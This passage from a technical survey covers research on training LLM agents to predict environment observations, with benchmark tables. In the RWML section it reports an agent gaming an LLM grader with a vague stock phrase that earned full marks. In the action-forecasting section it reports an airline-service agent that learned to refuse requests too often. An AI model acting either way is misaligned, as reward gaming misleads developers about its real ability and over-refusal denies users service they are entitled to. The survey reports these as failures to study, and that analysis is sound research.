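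| Imitation of experts | 82.5% | 43.7% |

RWML alone does not replace task rewards on ALFWorld, but using it before RL improved on RL alone by 6.9 points. It also damaged other abilities less than exact fine-tuning did. After training on ALFWorld, the 7B model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3% to 74.9% with RWML and to 67.2% with exact fine-tuning. The newer 8B model lost less than a point with either method.

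The results were sensitive to the choice of reward. When a larger language model graded the predictions, the agent learned to write that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1", and it received full marks without predicting what those contents were. Its success rate on ALFWorld dropped to 3.6%.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ALFWorld experiment in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, though the two papers share an author, so the repetition isn't fully independent. Putting RWML before RL raised success from 84.6% to 87.0% on familiar tasks and from 71.9% to 81.8% on out-of-domain ones. Exact fine-tuning before RL did much more harm than in the original paper, lowering success to 66.4% and 55.2%. Xu and colleagues also compared how each stage changes the model's weights. The changes respond to many of the same input features but affect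 nearly unrelated outputs, which suggests that RL does more than repeat what the prediction stage did.

### Whether the predictions have to be right

These results do not establish that agents improve *because* they predict better. The RWML team ran a control that rewarded any well-formed answer, whatever it predicted. It reached only 15.1% on ALFWorld, which seems to confirm that the content matters. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* casts doubt on that conclusion. Its experiments kept the RWML procedure and changed only the reward. In one version, the model earned its reward for matching a real observation taken from an unrelated step. In another, a coin flip decided. For a 7B model on ALFWorld, before any RL on task success:

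| Reward | Accuracy of predictions | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| Matching the true next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Matching an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% |

Training on the wrong observations made the model much worse at prediction but still produced about 89% of the improvement in success, and training with random rewards produced 73%. All three trained agents weighed alternative actions more often, and the share of steps spent repeating a cycle fell from 24.7% to between 1.9% and 3.3%. The prompts in these tests listed the allowed actions. When the agents had to come up with actions without a list, the one trained on true observations did worst, at 9.0% compared with more than 14% for the others.

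GRPO likely explains why the coin-flip result seems to conflict with the RWML team's control. If nearly every answer is well formed, most groups have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. Coin-flip rewards usually differ within a group, so they keep changing the weights. The RWML control may therefore have removed most of the training along with the prediction. If so, it cannot rule out that the training process itself produced much of the gain.

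Chen and colleagues, however, found that uncorrected boards hurt performance. The difference may come from the environments. A language model has already learned a lot about kitchens and may mainly need to stop repeating itself, but a Sokoban grid written in symbols is unfamiliar to it. No one has run the mismatched-observation test on Early Experience's combination of prediction and expert demonstrations.

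### Baselines, demonstrations and access to the environment

The RWML paper also repeated Early Experience on ALFWorld with the 7B model and found almost no advantage over imitation. Imitation scored 82.5%, prediction 83.1% and self-reflection 83.3%. One reason may be a stronger baseline. On familiar tasks, this imitation agent reached 84.9%, compared with 78.1% for Zhang and colleagues' imitation agent and 82.8% for their version with prediction. Unlike the original study, the RWML paper mixed the prediction examples with the demonstrations instead of training in two stages, and it used GPT-4o to write the reflections because the 7B model could not reliably write coherent ones.

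A very small number of demonstrations may not be enough. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed the prediction stage with imitation of only 32 demonstrations, and a 1.5B model's success on ALFWorld fell from 12.0% to 3.1%. After RL, the model trained with prediction was slightly ahead, at 76.8% against 74.0% without it. The gap was similar for a 7B model, at about 2 points. Both gaps are close to the variation between the three runs.

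Cai and colleagues argue that agents should not be trained to predict the next observation, because it often omits what they need to know. They instead have the agent list its beliefs and open questions, search other recorded steps for evidence, and learn from a written answer. This raised the scores after RL to 83.1% and 90.1%. However, a 30B model wrote the answers, while the prediction baseline on ALFWorld learned from the game's raw text, so the larger model's knowledge may have contributed to the improvement.

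Nearly all this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a larger experiment that uses prediction as a warm-up. Early Experience also requires an environment that developers can repeatedly reset to the same state, since trying nine actions from one page means restoring that page nine times. This is easy in WebShop, a simulated shop, but one of the alternative actions recorded there is pressing "Buy Now", which would place an order in a real shop.

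## Microsoft's ECHO, which trains agents to predict terminal output during reinforcement learning

SPA and RWML finish their prediction training before RL begins. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) instead make prediction part of RL for agents that type commands into a terminal. They argue that ordinary RL wastes most of what an agent could learn from the terminal.

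### Two losses from one pass

GRPO masks the terminal's output, so an agent reads it but never trains on it, and a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. In Microsoft's training runs, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, often solved the task in fewer than 15% of its rollouts. The failed rollouts still contained the terminal's output after each command.

ECHO (Environment Cross-entropy Hybrid Objective) adds a second loss for those answers:

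total loss = GRPO loss on action tokens + λ × prediction loss on observation tokens

prediction loss = − (1 / number of observation tokens) × Σ log p(observation token | everything before it)

The prediction loss is cross-entropy, the same quantity that pretraining minimises, and λ sets its weight. The main experiments use λ = 0.05.

ECHO adds almost no computation to training. GRPO already has to run the whole rollout through the model, because the probability of each command depends on the terminal output before it. In that forward pass, the model also predicts each token of the terminal's output. ECHO takes the probabilities the model gave to the tokens the terminal actually printed and uses them to compute an extra loss term. It therefore needs no further rollouts, second forward pass or separate model. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* found that a similar method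 increased the time per training step by about 2%.

The Microsoft team leaves the training software's standard warnings about malformed commands out of the prediction loss. The model memorises these warnings within about 60 steps, while real terminal output keeps changing as the agent tries new things.

### How much a rollout can teach

A pass/fail reward carries little information. If 15% of rollouts succeed, learning the result of one rollout is worth, on average:

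−0.15 × log₂ 0.15 − 0.85 × log₂ 0.85 = 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61 bits

Suppose the terminal printed 3,000 tokens during the same rollout. Before RL, Qwen3-14B's cross-entropy on terminal output from tasks like those used in training was 0.24 nats per token. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) The output then carries 3,000 × 0.24 = 720 nats, or about 1,000 bits, which is about 1,700 times as much as the reward.

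That ratio greatly overstates the advantage, because most of those bits have nothing to do with the task. Many encode timestamps, byte counts and arbitrary file names that training cannot make predictable. After training with ECHO, the same measurement was 0.07 nats per token, so roughly 300 of the 1,000 bits remained unpredictable. Most of the rest repeat from one rollout to the next, and a model that has learned the format of an error message gains little from seeing it again. The 0.61 bits, however, directly concern what the developers want to improve. The calculation still shows why ECHO can learn even from a group in which every attempt failed.

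### Results on terminal tasks

Shrivastava and colleagues trained on 8,770 terminal tasks, all of which GPT-5 had solved at least once in 16 attempts. They trained each model for 500 steps, once with GRPO alone and once with ECHO. One of the three starting models was a Qwen3-8B that other developers had already fine-tuned on about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model, GLM-4.6. The table shows success rates in a single attempt, on 100 tasks held out from the training collection and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark:

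| Starting model | Test | Before RL | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Held-out tasks | 34.2% | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | Held-out tasks | 35.3% | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | Held-out tasks | 38.5% | 63.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |

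ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's score on TerminalBench-2.0 for the two plain models, but even the best of these agents failed about nine times in ten. Each agent attempted each of the benchmark's 89 tasks five times. The 8B model succeeded in 12 of 445 attempts with GRPO and 23 with ECHO, while the 14B model went from 23 successes to 48. The team estimates that each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which implies about 2.1 points for the difference between two independent scores. The 14B model's gain of 5.6 points is much larger than that. The 8B model's gain of 2.5 points is only slightly larger, but its gain of 8.8 points on the held-out tasks makes a real improvement more likely.

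On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO gave the model trained on demonstrations only one extra success, 35 instead of 34. On the held-out tasks, the same model gained 9.6 points, the most of the three models, which suggests that the demonstrations had not made ECHO redundant. Shrivastava and colleagues do find that ECHO can replace part of the demonstrations' value. Without any demonstrations, it brought the plain 8B model level with the demonstration-trained GRPO model on the held-out tasks, and halfway there on TerminalBench-2.0. They suggest that TerminalBench-2.0 also requires strategy, such as knowing how to break up a task, which predicting a terminal's output may not teach.

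An independent test also found that ECHO had little benefit for models already trained on expert demonstrations. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, then compared GRPO with ECHO. On TerminalBench-2.0, the 4B model solved 5.9% of tasks in one attempt with ECHO and 5.6% with GRPO. The 8B model did worse with ECHO, solving 9.6% compared with 12.3% for GRPO. With 16 attempts per task, the 8B model solved 25.8% with ECHO and 23.6% with GRPO, a difference close to the margin of error.

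The same paper reports better results from moving the prediction loss to the fine-tuning stage and leaving RL unchanged. Fine-tuning on the expert's commands alone made the models worse at predicting terminal output than before. Training on both the commands and the output prevented this, and after GRPO the 4B model reached 7.2% instead of 5.6%. The 8B model again succeeded less often on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more often within 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

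ECHO also speeds up training in some cases. With ECHO, the plain 8B model took 240 steps to match GRPO's best combined score on three evaluation sets, compared with 460 steps with GRPO. The 8B model with demonstrations took 260 steps instead of 400. On the hardest of the three sets, ECHO was 2.3 times as fast as GRPO for the plain 8B model but slower for the one with demonstrations. The paper's figure of 1.5 to 2.3 times fewer steps applies to the 8B models, apart from that slower case. The 14B model needed 380 steps with either method, though it went on to a higher score with ECHO.

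### When prediction gets too much weight

The team tried seven values of λ between 0.001 and 0.2, and those from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. Smaller values had too little effect on prediction. At 0.1, the agents stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into useless behaviour with easily predicted output. For example, an agent that lists the same folder over and over can easily predict what the terminal will print.

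ECHO does not reward such behaviour directly. The terminal's text is already fixed when the update happens, so the prediction loss only trains the model to predict that text better. But the prediction loss and the GRPO loss change the same weights, so a large enough prediction update can damage the model's ability to choose commands. This damage probably also compounds, because a degraded agent fails more often. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no learning signal, and only the prediction loss updates the model.

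Shrivastava and colleagues also tested training with terminal prediction as the only loss. They took their strongest 8B agent, switched off the verifier, and let it practise for up to 100 more steps. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks. It rose by 10 points from about 11% on PyTerm, a set of Python scripting tasks, and by 5.2 points on another set, but fell by 3.9 points on a fourth. For every set except the held-out tasks, the team had to discard rollouts with malformed commands, because otherwise the agent might mainly learn to predict the results of its own mistakes.

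These are the best changes the team found during each run, which makes the method look better. The agent had also already trained for 500 steps with a verifier. Still, it is striking that a success rate can rise at all when the agent isn't told which attempts succeeded. The team attributes the mixed results to the fact that a Python script prints errors that point to what needs fixing, while the tasks in the fourth set depend more on files and processes that the terminal doesn't show.

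### Prime Intellect's experiments

*True Agents Model the World*, published by Prime Intellect in June 2026, uses the largest model in these ECHO experiments. Prime Intellect, which develops open-source software for RL, trained agents to write programs in Forth, an old programming language that language models know poorly. An agent could submit code to a compiler, run it on inputs of its choice and search the documentation, but it never saw the tests that determined its reward.

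GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token, was very sensitive to λ. At 0.05, the value that worked for Microsoft, the model's performance on Forth began to collapse after about 50 steps. At 0.005, it beat plain RL on unseen Forth problems for most of the first 500 steps, while using slightly fewer turns and doing no worse in other environments. Its Forth scores then dropped suddenly. By then it had seen each of the 419 training problems nearly ten times, so Prime Intellect suspects overfitting, though it can't rule out a random crash. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, tolerated values of λ as high as 1.0 for 500 steps. Microsoft and Prime Intellect average the prediction loss differently and use different optimisers, so a value that is safe in one setup may not be safe in another.

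With Qwen3-4B, ECHO's clearest benefit was generalisation. Agents trained with and without ECHO earned about the same reward on the training problems, which had difficulty levels 0 to 5, but the ECHO agents did better on unseen problems at level 6. They also did better at Wordle, a word-guessing game that requires reasoning from feedback, although they had trained only on Forth.

Transfer to two other environments was inconsistent. On a set of varied tool-use tasks, ECHO did worse than plain RL when the agents had trained with up to 200 turns per problem, and better when they had trained with at most 10. On questions that require web searches, ECHO agents scored higher than plain RL agents in one set of experiments and lower in another. Prime Intellect attributes the difference to how often each agent had learned to consult the Forth documentation, a habit that carries over to searching the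 web. If so, the web-search scores reflect the agents' habits more than their understanding of how an environment responds. The company was still developing the Forth environment during the Qwen3-4B experiments, so these comparisons are preliminary.

Prime Intellect also trained agents directly on web search. With λ = 0.05, the agent at first did better than plain RL on unseen questions, which is surprising because search results can't be worked out from the query. Shortly before step 600, its score on unseen questions crashed while its training reward kept rising, a typical sign of overfitting. Prime Intellect says this happened after about one pass through the training questions, but at its stated figures of 2,230 questions and 16 per step, it would be about four passes.

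In Forth, by contrast, Qwen3-4B showed no overfitting after 38 passes when it predicted only compiler and program output. One run that also predicted the documentation collapsed after about 600 steps. Prime Intellect concludes that developers can train for many passes on output that follows general rules, but should train only once on output that a model can memorise.

Prime Intellect's results also conflict with Microsoft's on training without rewards. In short early tests, a 4B model trained on prediction alone clearly got worse at its tasks, and the company advises against ever switching off the RL loss. It has since added ECHO to its training library, where observations stay masked by default, according to the documentation.

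### Which observations are worth predicting

When the agent runs `ls` in the sales folder, it can predict that the listing will contain `report.py`, but it cannot know that the other file is `sales_2026.csv`. That name is the most useful part of the output. A timestamp in the same listing would be just as unpredictable but useless. Cross-entropy gives the strongest training signal on the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, whether or not they are useful.

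PaW, the method in the co-training paper, changes the loss to weaken that push. If p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, the size of the gradient on that token's score is:

cross-entropy: 1 − p

PaW: p × (1 − p)

For a token with a probability of 0.01, such as part of a random product code, the gradient falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. For a token with a probability of 0.15, it falls only from 0.85 to 0.13. PaW ignores tokens whose probability already exceeds 0.2, so most of its training signal comes from tokens with low but not negligible probabilities. It also trains prediction only on the 75% of steps where the agent's choice of action was least certain.

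Finally, PaW adjusts λ to each group's results:

λ = 1 − (mean reward of the group / maximum reward)

λ is 0.75 if one attempt in four succeeds and zero if all four do. Training therefore shifts from prediction to rewards as the agent succeeds more often.

For a 1.5B Qwen model, averaged over three runs, the success rates were:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0% | 60.6% |
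| GRPO with PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with ordinary cross-entropy | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| PaW with observations matched to the wrong actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW with random tokens as observations | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The poor result in the third row may not apply to ECHO as Microsoft designed it, because that run kept PaW's adaptive weight. That weight is close to 1 while an agent is failing, about twenty times Microsoft's value. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ECHO itself on a 7B model, and it beat GRPO on ALFWorld (94.5% to 90.5%) and WebShop (71.5% to 64.5%). In ScienceWorld, the ECHO agent completed slightly more tasks than the GRPO agent (67.5% to 64.5%) but had a lower average score (44.8 to 52.8).

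PaW helped most where rewards were rarest. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B almost never succeeded on WebShop under GRPO and finished at 4.0%. With PaW it reached 62.2%, because the prediction loss kept it learning until its first successes gave GRPO rewards to use. A 14B Qwen model gained only 2.4 points over the 74.7% it reached with GRPO alone.

PaW's rule has an obvious weakness. It judges a token by its probability, so it would neglect `sales_2026.csv` along with the timestamp. Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, try to measure relevance instead. They split each observation into pieces, such as the sentences of a search result, and show the model one piece at a time in place of the whole observation. Each piece gets a score:

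score = average log-probability, per token, of the agent's actual next response, given the history and that piece alone

Only pieces that score more than half a standard deviation above the observation's average become prediction targets. If the agent's next step was to open `sales_2026.csv`, the line containing that filename would make the step much more probable and would probably pass the threshold, while the timestamp would not.

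On questions that require several searches, the results were:

| Training | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.9% | 35.8% |
| ECHO | 17.7% | 38.2% |
| Predicting only the selected text | 22.1% | 40.5% |

ECHO performed worse than GRPO in several other small-model tests in the same paper, while selection improved on both in every comparison. The selection rule can still go wrong because it finds the text that supports the agent's next action, even when that action was a mistake. It also can't help when the next observation contains nothing useful. This problem led Cai and colleagues to have the agent gather evidence from other recorded steps.

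### Whether better prediction causes the gains

The Microsoft team tested whether ECHO had taught its agents how terminals behave by measuring how well the agents predicted the terminal's output in 2,168 rollouts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. For the 14B model, ECHO cut the cross-entropy from 0.24 to 0.07 nats per token on the held-out tasks, and from 0.39 to 0.31 and from 0.30 to 0.23 on two less familiar sets. GRPO alone barely changed the cross-entropy.

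Yet GRPO alone had raised the same model's success on the held-out tasks from 35.3% to 60.3%. An agent can therefore become far more successful without getting noticeably better at predicting its environment, perhaps by learning which commands tend to work. Better prediction may still explain the further gain from ECHO, but ECHO's agents improving at both prediction and the tasks is weak evidence that one improvement caused the other.

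The mismatched observations in the PaW experiment provide a better test. Pairing observations with the wrong actions preserved only 2.2 of the 7.9 points gained on ALFWorld and 0.6 of the 8 points gained on WebShop, which suggests that most of the gain doesn't come from simply having more text to predict. The random tokens are a weaker control because PaW's loss hardly responds to tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, so that run was close to plain GRPO by design.

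This result seems to contradict *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, in which mismatched observations preserved most of the benefit of RWML. The results may differ because that study measured agents before any RL on task success, when almost any training made them repeat themselves less. In the PaW experiment, every agent also learned from task rewards, which can correct such habits without help from prediction. Any further benefit from prediction may then have depended on learning how the environment actually responds. Nobody has yet tested mismatched observations with ECHO's own loss on terminal tasks.

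Even if the content matters, an agent's own actions may be a better prediction target than the environment's replies. Yu and colleagues also trained agents to predict their next few actions, using only successful rollouts. Actions are short and contain little irrelevant text. On the 7B model, predicting actions beat ECHO by 77.0% to 71.5% on WebShop, 72.5% to 67.5% on ScienceWorld, and one percentage point on ALFWorld.

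However, forecasting actions requires successful rollouts, and it teaches the agent to repeat whatever those rollouts have in common. In simulated airline customer service, most early successes came from requests the agent was supposed to refuse. The agent learned to refuse too often, and its success rate was 16.2%, compared with 26.2% for GRPO alone. ECHO can learn from an agent that has not yet succeeded at anything, which is also when PaW produced its largest gain.

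## Word2World and DreamGym, two tests of language models as simulators

An agent trained with ECHO still needs a real terminal to produce the output it learns to predict. Two projects from late 2025 tested whether a language model can replace the real environment. Word2World measured how closely a fine-tuned model can imitate an environment over a whole task. DreamGym used RL to train agents in an environment simulated by a language model, then tested them in the real one.

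### How closely a fine-tuned model imitates an environment

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate five text environments. They call the work Word2World and first released it in December 2025. The environments are the familiar ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, plus TextWorld, which generates text adventure games, and StableToolBench, which consists of requests to online services and the services' replies.

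Li and colleagues collected training data by having GPT-4o play 40,000 rollouts in each of ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 in WebShop. They kept the failed rollouts too. StableToolBench supplied 160,000 single requests with their replies. The simulator learned to use the history and the latest action to predict the next observation and whether the agent had completed the task.

A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real observation exactly. The table compares the fine-tuned simulators with leading models of 2025, which saw three examples in the prompt but had no special training:

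| Simulator | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 67.13% | 49.44% | 44.27% | 65.90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 77.04% | 73.08% | 49.12% | 56.65% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 61.85% | 61.20% | 40.35% | 66.09% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.87% | 98.60% | 70.60% | 79.05% | 48.90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 99.71% | 98.64% | 70.45% | 77.24% | 49.25% |

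The small fine-tuned models beat much larger prompted ones in every environment, but exact matching exaggerates the difference because the prompted models weren't trained on each environment's wording. Without any examples, GPT-5 scored 13.06% on ScienceWorld, compared with 40.68% for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. Three examples raised GPT-5's score to 49.44%, probably by showing it the environment's wording, since three examples can't convey much science.

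The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld also depend on giving the simulator information that the agent doesn't have. The simulator's prompt describes the full initial state, including the sponge and pencil inside a closed drawer. When the agent opens the drawer, the simulator can look up the contents instead of guessing them. Li and colleagues argue that this matches practical use, since a developer can generate a random kitchen and give its description to the simulator. The 99.87% score therefore measures how well the model applies the game's rules and tracks changes, and is little evidence of how well it infers hidden facts.

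The simulators did worse in environments such as shops and web services, which are too large to describe fully in a prompt. In one StableToolBench example, the request was for the international codes of Japanese banks. The real service returned entries such as AEON Bank with the code AEONJPJ1XXX. The simulator returned a neatly formatted list that included a "Mukamal Bank" with the code 01234567. An agent could learn from this reply how to call the service and read its output, but not which banks exist.

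### Compounding errors and the consistency ratio

A small error rate at each step can add up over a long task. Suppose that every prediction has the same independent chance of being right, and that a single error ruins the rollout. The chance that a rollout survives is then the accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps:

ALFWorld, 30 steps: 0.9987³⁰ ≈ 0.96

WebShop, 10 steps: 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

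By this calculation, a simulated shop would be nearly useless. To measure the actual damage, Li and colleagues let an agent complete a task in the simulator, then replayed its actions in the real environment. They compared the results with the agent's ordinary performance:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent works in the real environment

GPT-5, for example, completed 51.0% of tasks in the real WebShop. The actions it chose in the simulated shop completed 31.2% when replayed, for a ratio of 0.61. Replay is a demanding test because the agent cannot react if the real page differs from the simulated one. These are the averages for seven agents, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the Qwen simulator:

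| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success according to the simulator | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The Llama simulator had a ratio of 0.76 on WebShop and ratios similar to Qwen's elsewhere. The WebShop ratio is far above 0.09, and the gap is even larger for TextWorld, where the corresponding figure is 0.706¹⁰, or only 0.03.

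Many prediction errors are harmless because they leave the agent's next action unchanged. When an agent in TextWorld examined a wooden door, the real game returned "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the simulator generated a description saying the door "looks well-built". The prediction failed the exact-match test, but the agent unlocked the door with the same key either way. A wrong price for a shirt matters only if the agent considers buying that shirt.

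The errors also aren't independent. In WebShop they cluster on the pages of search results, which the simulator can't predict without knowing the shop's catalogue. In a seven-step session with one search, a simulator that always got the search page wrong and everything else right would be 86% accurate, yet it could send every agent after products that don't exist. When Li and colleagues started simulated sessions with real search results, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

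A high ratio does not always mean that the simulator is good. TextWorld's instructions spell out almost every step, such as opening the trunk, taking the key and heading east, so an agent can often succeed without learning much from the observations. The ratio can also exceed 1, because it compares two overall success rates and does not require the same tasks to succeed in both. For weak agents, a few tasks can change the ratio a lot. GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 1.27 in ALFWorld with the Llama simulator, although its success rate rose only from 7.7% to 9.7%.

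The simulator's errors in judging success are a more serious problem for RL, because an agent could be rewarded for actions that fail or miss rewards for actions that work. In TextWorld, the Qwen simulator labeled all of GPT-4o-mini's rollouts successful, but only 69.4% succeeded when replayed in the real environment. In ScienceWorld, it undercounted Claude Sonnet 4.5's successes, labeling 45.6% of rollouts successful when 58.0% succeeded in the real environment.

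### Data, model size and varied behaviour

The amount of data and the model size a simulator needs both depend on the environment. In ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, accuracy stopped improving noticeably after about 20,000 rollouts. In WebShop it kept improving up to about 70,000, and in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000 examples. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the 1.5-billion model was large enough to learn most of the rules in the structured environments, while larger models kept doing better in WebShop and StableToolBench.

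The ALFWorld simulators also worked in rooms and layouts absent from their training data. The Qwen simulator had a consistency ratio of 0.94 in new layouts of familiar rooms and 0.96 in new types of room. It received a description of each new room before starting, so it had to apply familiar rules to a new list of furniture and objects.

Li and colleagues also trained one simulator on several environments at once, using 1,000 rollouts from each. It usually did better than separate simulators trained on 1,000 rollouts each, especially in TextWorld and WebShop, but it did worse on StableToolBench. Qwen-AgentWorld takes this approach much further, using a single model to simulate seven kinds of environment.

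A simulator trained only on a capable agent's behaviour may fail when a less capable agent does something unusual. This matters for RL, which often starts with an agent that is bad at the task. To test for this problem, Li and colleagues trained one ScienceWorld simulator on 4,000 rollouts by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 rollouts by each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which supplied none of the data, the consistency ratio was 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second.

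That number overstates how general the benefit was. GPT-4o-mini's replayed success rose only from 6.2% to 10.3%. Average replayed success across the four agents that had supplied no data was 33.3% with the GPT-4o rollouts and 33.7% with the mixture. The mixture made the ratio worse for two strong agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Varied behaviour helped the weakest agent most, which is still useful for a simulator meant for training.

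### Checking actions, producing data and preparing for RL

Li and colleagues tested their simulators in three roles. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so a mistake at checkout is final. The agent simulated the purchase before clicking "Buy Now" and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With at most ten checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to fifty. GPT-5 gained at most 2.8 points, or about six of the 200 test tasks.

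Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the failed checks that pile up in the agent's context and change its behaviour. Another likely reason is that more attempts give the agent more chances to find a purchase that the simulator wrongly approves.

Li and colleagues also used the simulators to generate demonstrations. They had an agent already trained with RL complete tasks in the real or simulated environment, then fine-tuned a 7B model on 1,000 successful rollouts from either source. The simulated rollouts worked about as well as real ones in both ScienceWorld and WebShop, even though the simulator determined which of them counted as successful. In ScienceWorld, combining 1,000 of each worked better than either set alone. This result does not yet show that simulators reduce the amount of real interaction needed, because they were trained on 40,000 to 70,000 real rollouts. They would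 reduce it only if developers used the same simulator to produce far more data.

In the remaining test, an agent learned to predict next states from 1,000 rollouts before ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO, much as in Early Experience. This improved results in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, by 15% in ScienceWorld according to the paper's abstract. The baseline skipped the prediction stage and got no other training in its place, so some of the gain may come from the extra updates.

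### How DreamGym trains agents in a simulator

DreamGym uses the simulator as the training environment. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that an agent can learn without a perfect copy of an environment. They argue that practice should be varied and informative, with consequences that follow sensibly from the agent's actions. The team, most of them at Meta, first released the work in November 2025.

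The simulator, fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, writes a short list of the elements on a page instead of the page's full code. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a page can run to thousands of tokens while a typical click changes only a few elements, so some other simulators predict just the change. One of them, DynaWeb, describes the change in words and uses the description to reconstruct the next page.

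DreamGym's simulator reasons about what an action should lead to before it writes an observation. In one example from WebArena, the agent has to find the message of the first code commit that a programmer named Jack made in April 2023. The agent clicks on the total number of commits. The simulator reasons that this is the intended action and that a list of commits by date should follow, then writes such a list. When the agent opens the entry for 2 April, the simulator supplies a commit with the message "Add API migration notes".

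No such commit exists in a real repository. The simulator generated both the question and the answer, so the reward can only depend on whether the agent's answer matches the simulated pages. This may be enough to teach an agent to navigate a commit history, since the steps are the same whatever the commit message is.

To teach the simulator to reason, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a stronger language model annotate real rollouts. In WebShop, the stronger model saw the task and whether the rollout had succeeded. It wrote an outline of how the task should go, judged whether each action was likely to help, and explained how the shop should respond. The simulator then learned to write both the explanation and the next observation:

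loss = − log p(reasoning | history, action, retrieved examples) − log p(next observation | reasoning, history, action, retrieved examples)

Unlike a real website, DreamGym's simulator bases its responses partly on the user's goal, so it may respond to a poor search by leaving the desired product out of the results. This can make the feedback clearer, but it also means that the agent is partly learning the annotating model's standard of sensible behaviour.

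The retrieved examples in the formula help the simulator stay close to the facts. They come from a store of past transitions that initially contains only real ones. At each step, an embedding model compares the current state and action with those in the store, and the most similar examples are added to the simulator's prompt. During training, DreamGym adds new simulated transitions to the store, which keeps the examples relevant to what the agent is doing. A mistaken transition could also enter the store and influence later predictions.

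At the end of a rollout, the simulator gives a reward of 1 if it classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise. There is no separate verifier. GRPO or PPO then updates the agent as usual.

DreamGym also generates new tasks, starting from those that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. It gives each task a value based on the rewards from a group of n rollouts:

value = (1 / n) × Σ (reward − mean reward)²

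Chen, Zhao and colleagues call this reward entropy, although the formula is a variance. If one rollout in four succeeds, the value is 0.1875. It peaks at 0.25 when two succeed and is zero when all four succeed or all four fail. Groups with zero variance give GRPO no training signal. The simulator generates harder variations of the high-variance tasks, for instance turning a request to list living-room furniture by price into a search for discounted sofas under $500. A limit on the share of generated tasks keeps some of the original ones in training.

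The formula does not distinguish a suitably difficult task from one that the simulator grades inconsistently. If the simulator decided success by a coin flip, attempts would on average split evenly between success and failure, and the task would tend to look ideal for training.

### Results in the real environments

Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained three models in three simulated environments and tested them in the real ones. For comparison, they trained the same models by imitation and with RL on 80,000 real transitions, each consisting of one action and its result. They also tried a combination in which the agent trains in DreamGym first and then on 5,000 real transitions. The success rates with GRPO were:

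| Environment and model | Imitation | RL in the real environment | RL in DreamGym | DreamGym, then real RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama 3B | 32.0% | 62.1% | 59.3% | 70.5% |
| WebShop, Llama 8B | 35.1% | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 32.9% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3B | 61.7% | 65.3% | 62.1% | 65.0% |
| ALFWorld, Llama 8B | 68.0% | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
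| ALFWorld, Qwen 7B | 71.8% | 79.8% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama 3B | 6.1% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama 8B | 5.5% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |
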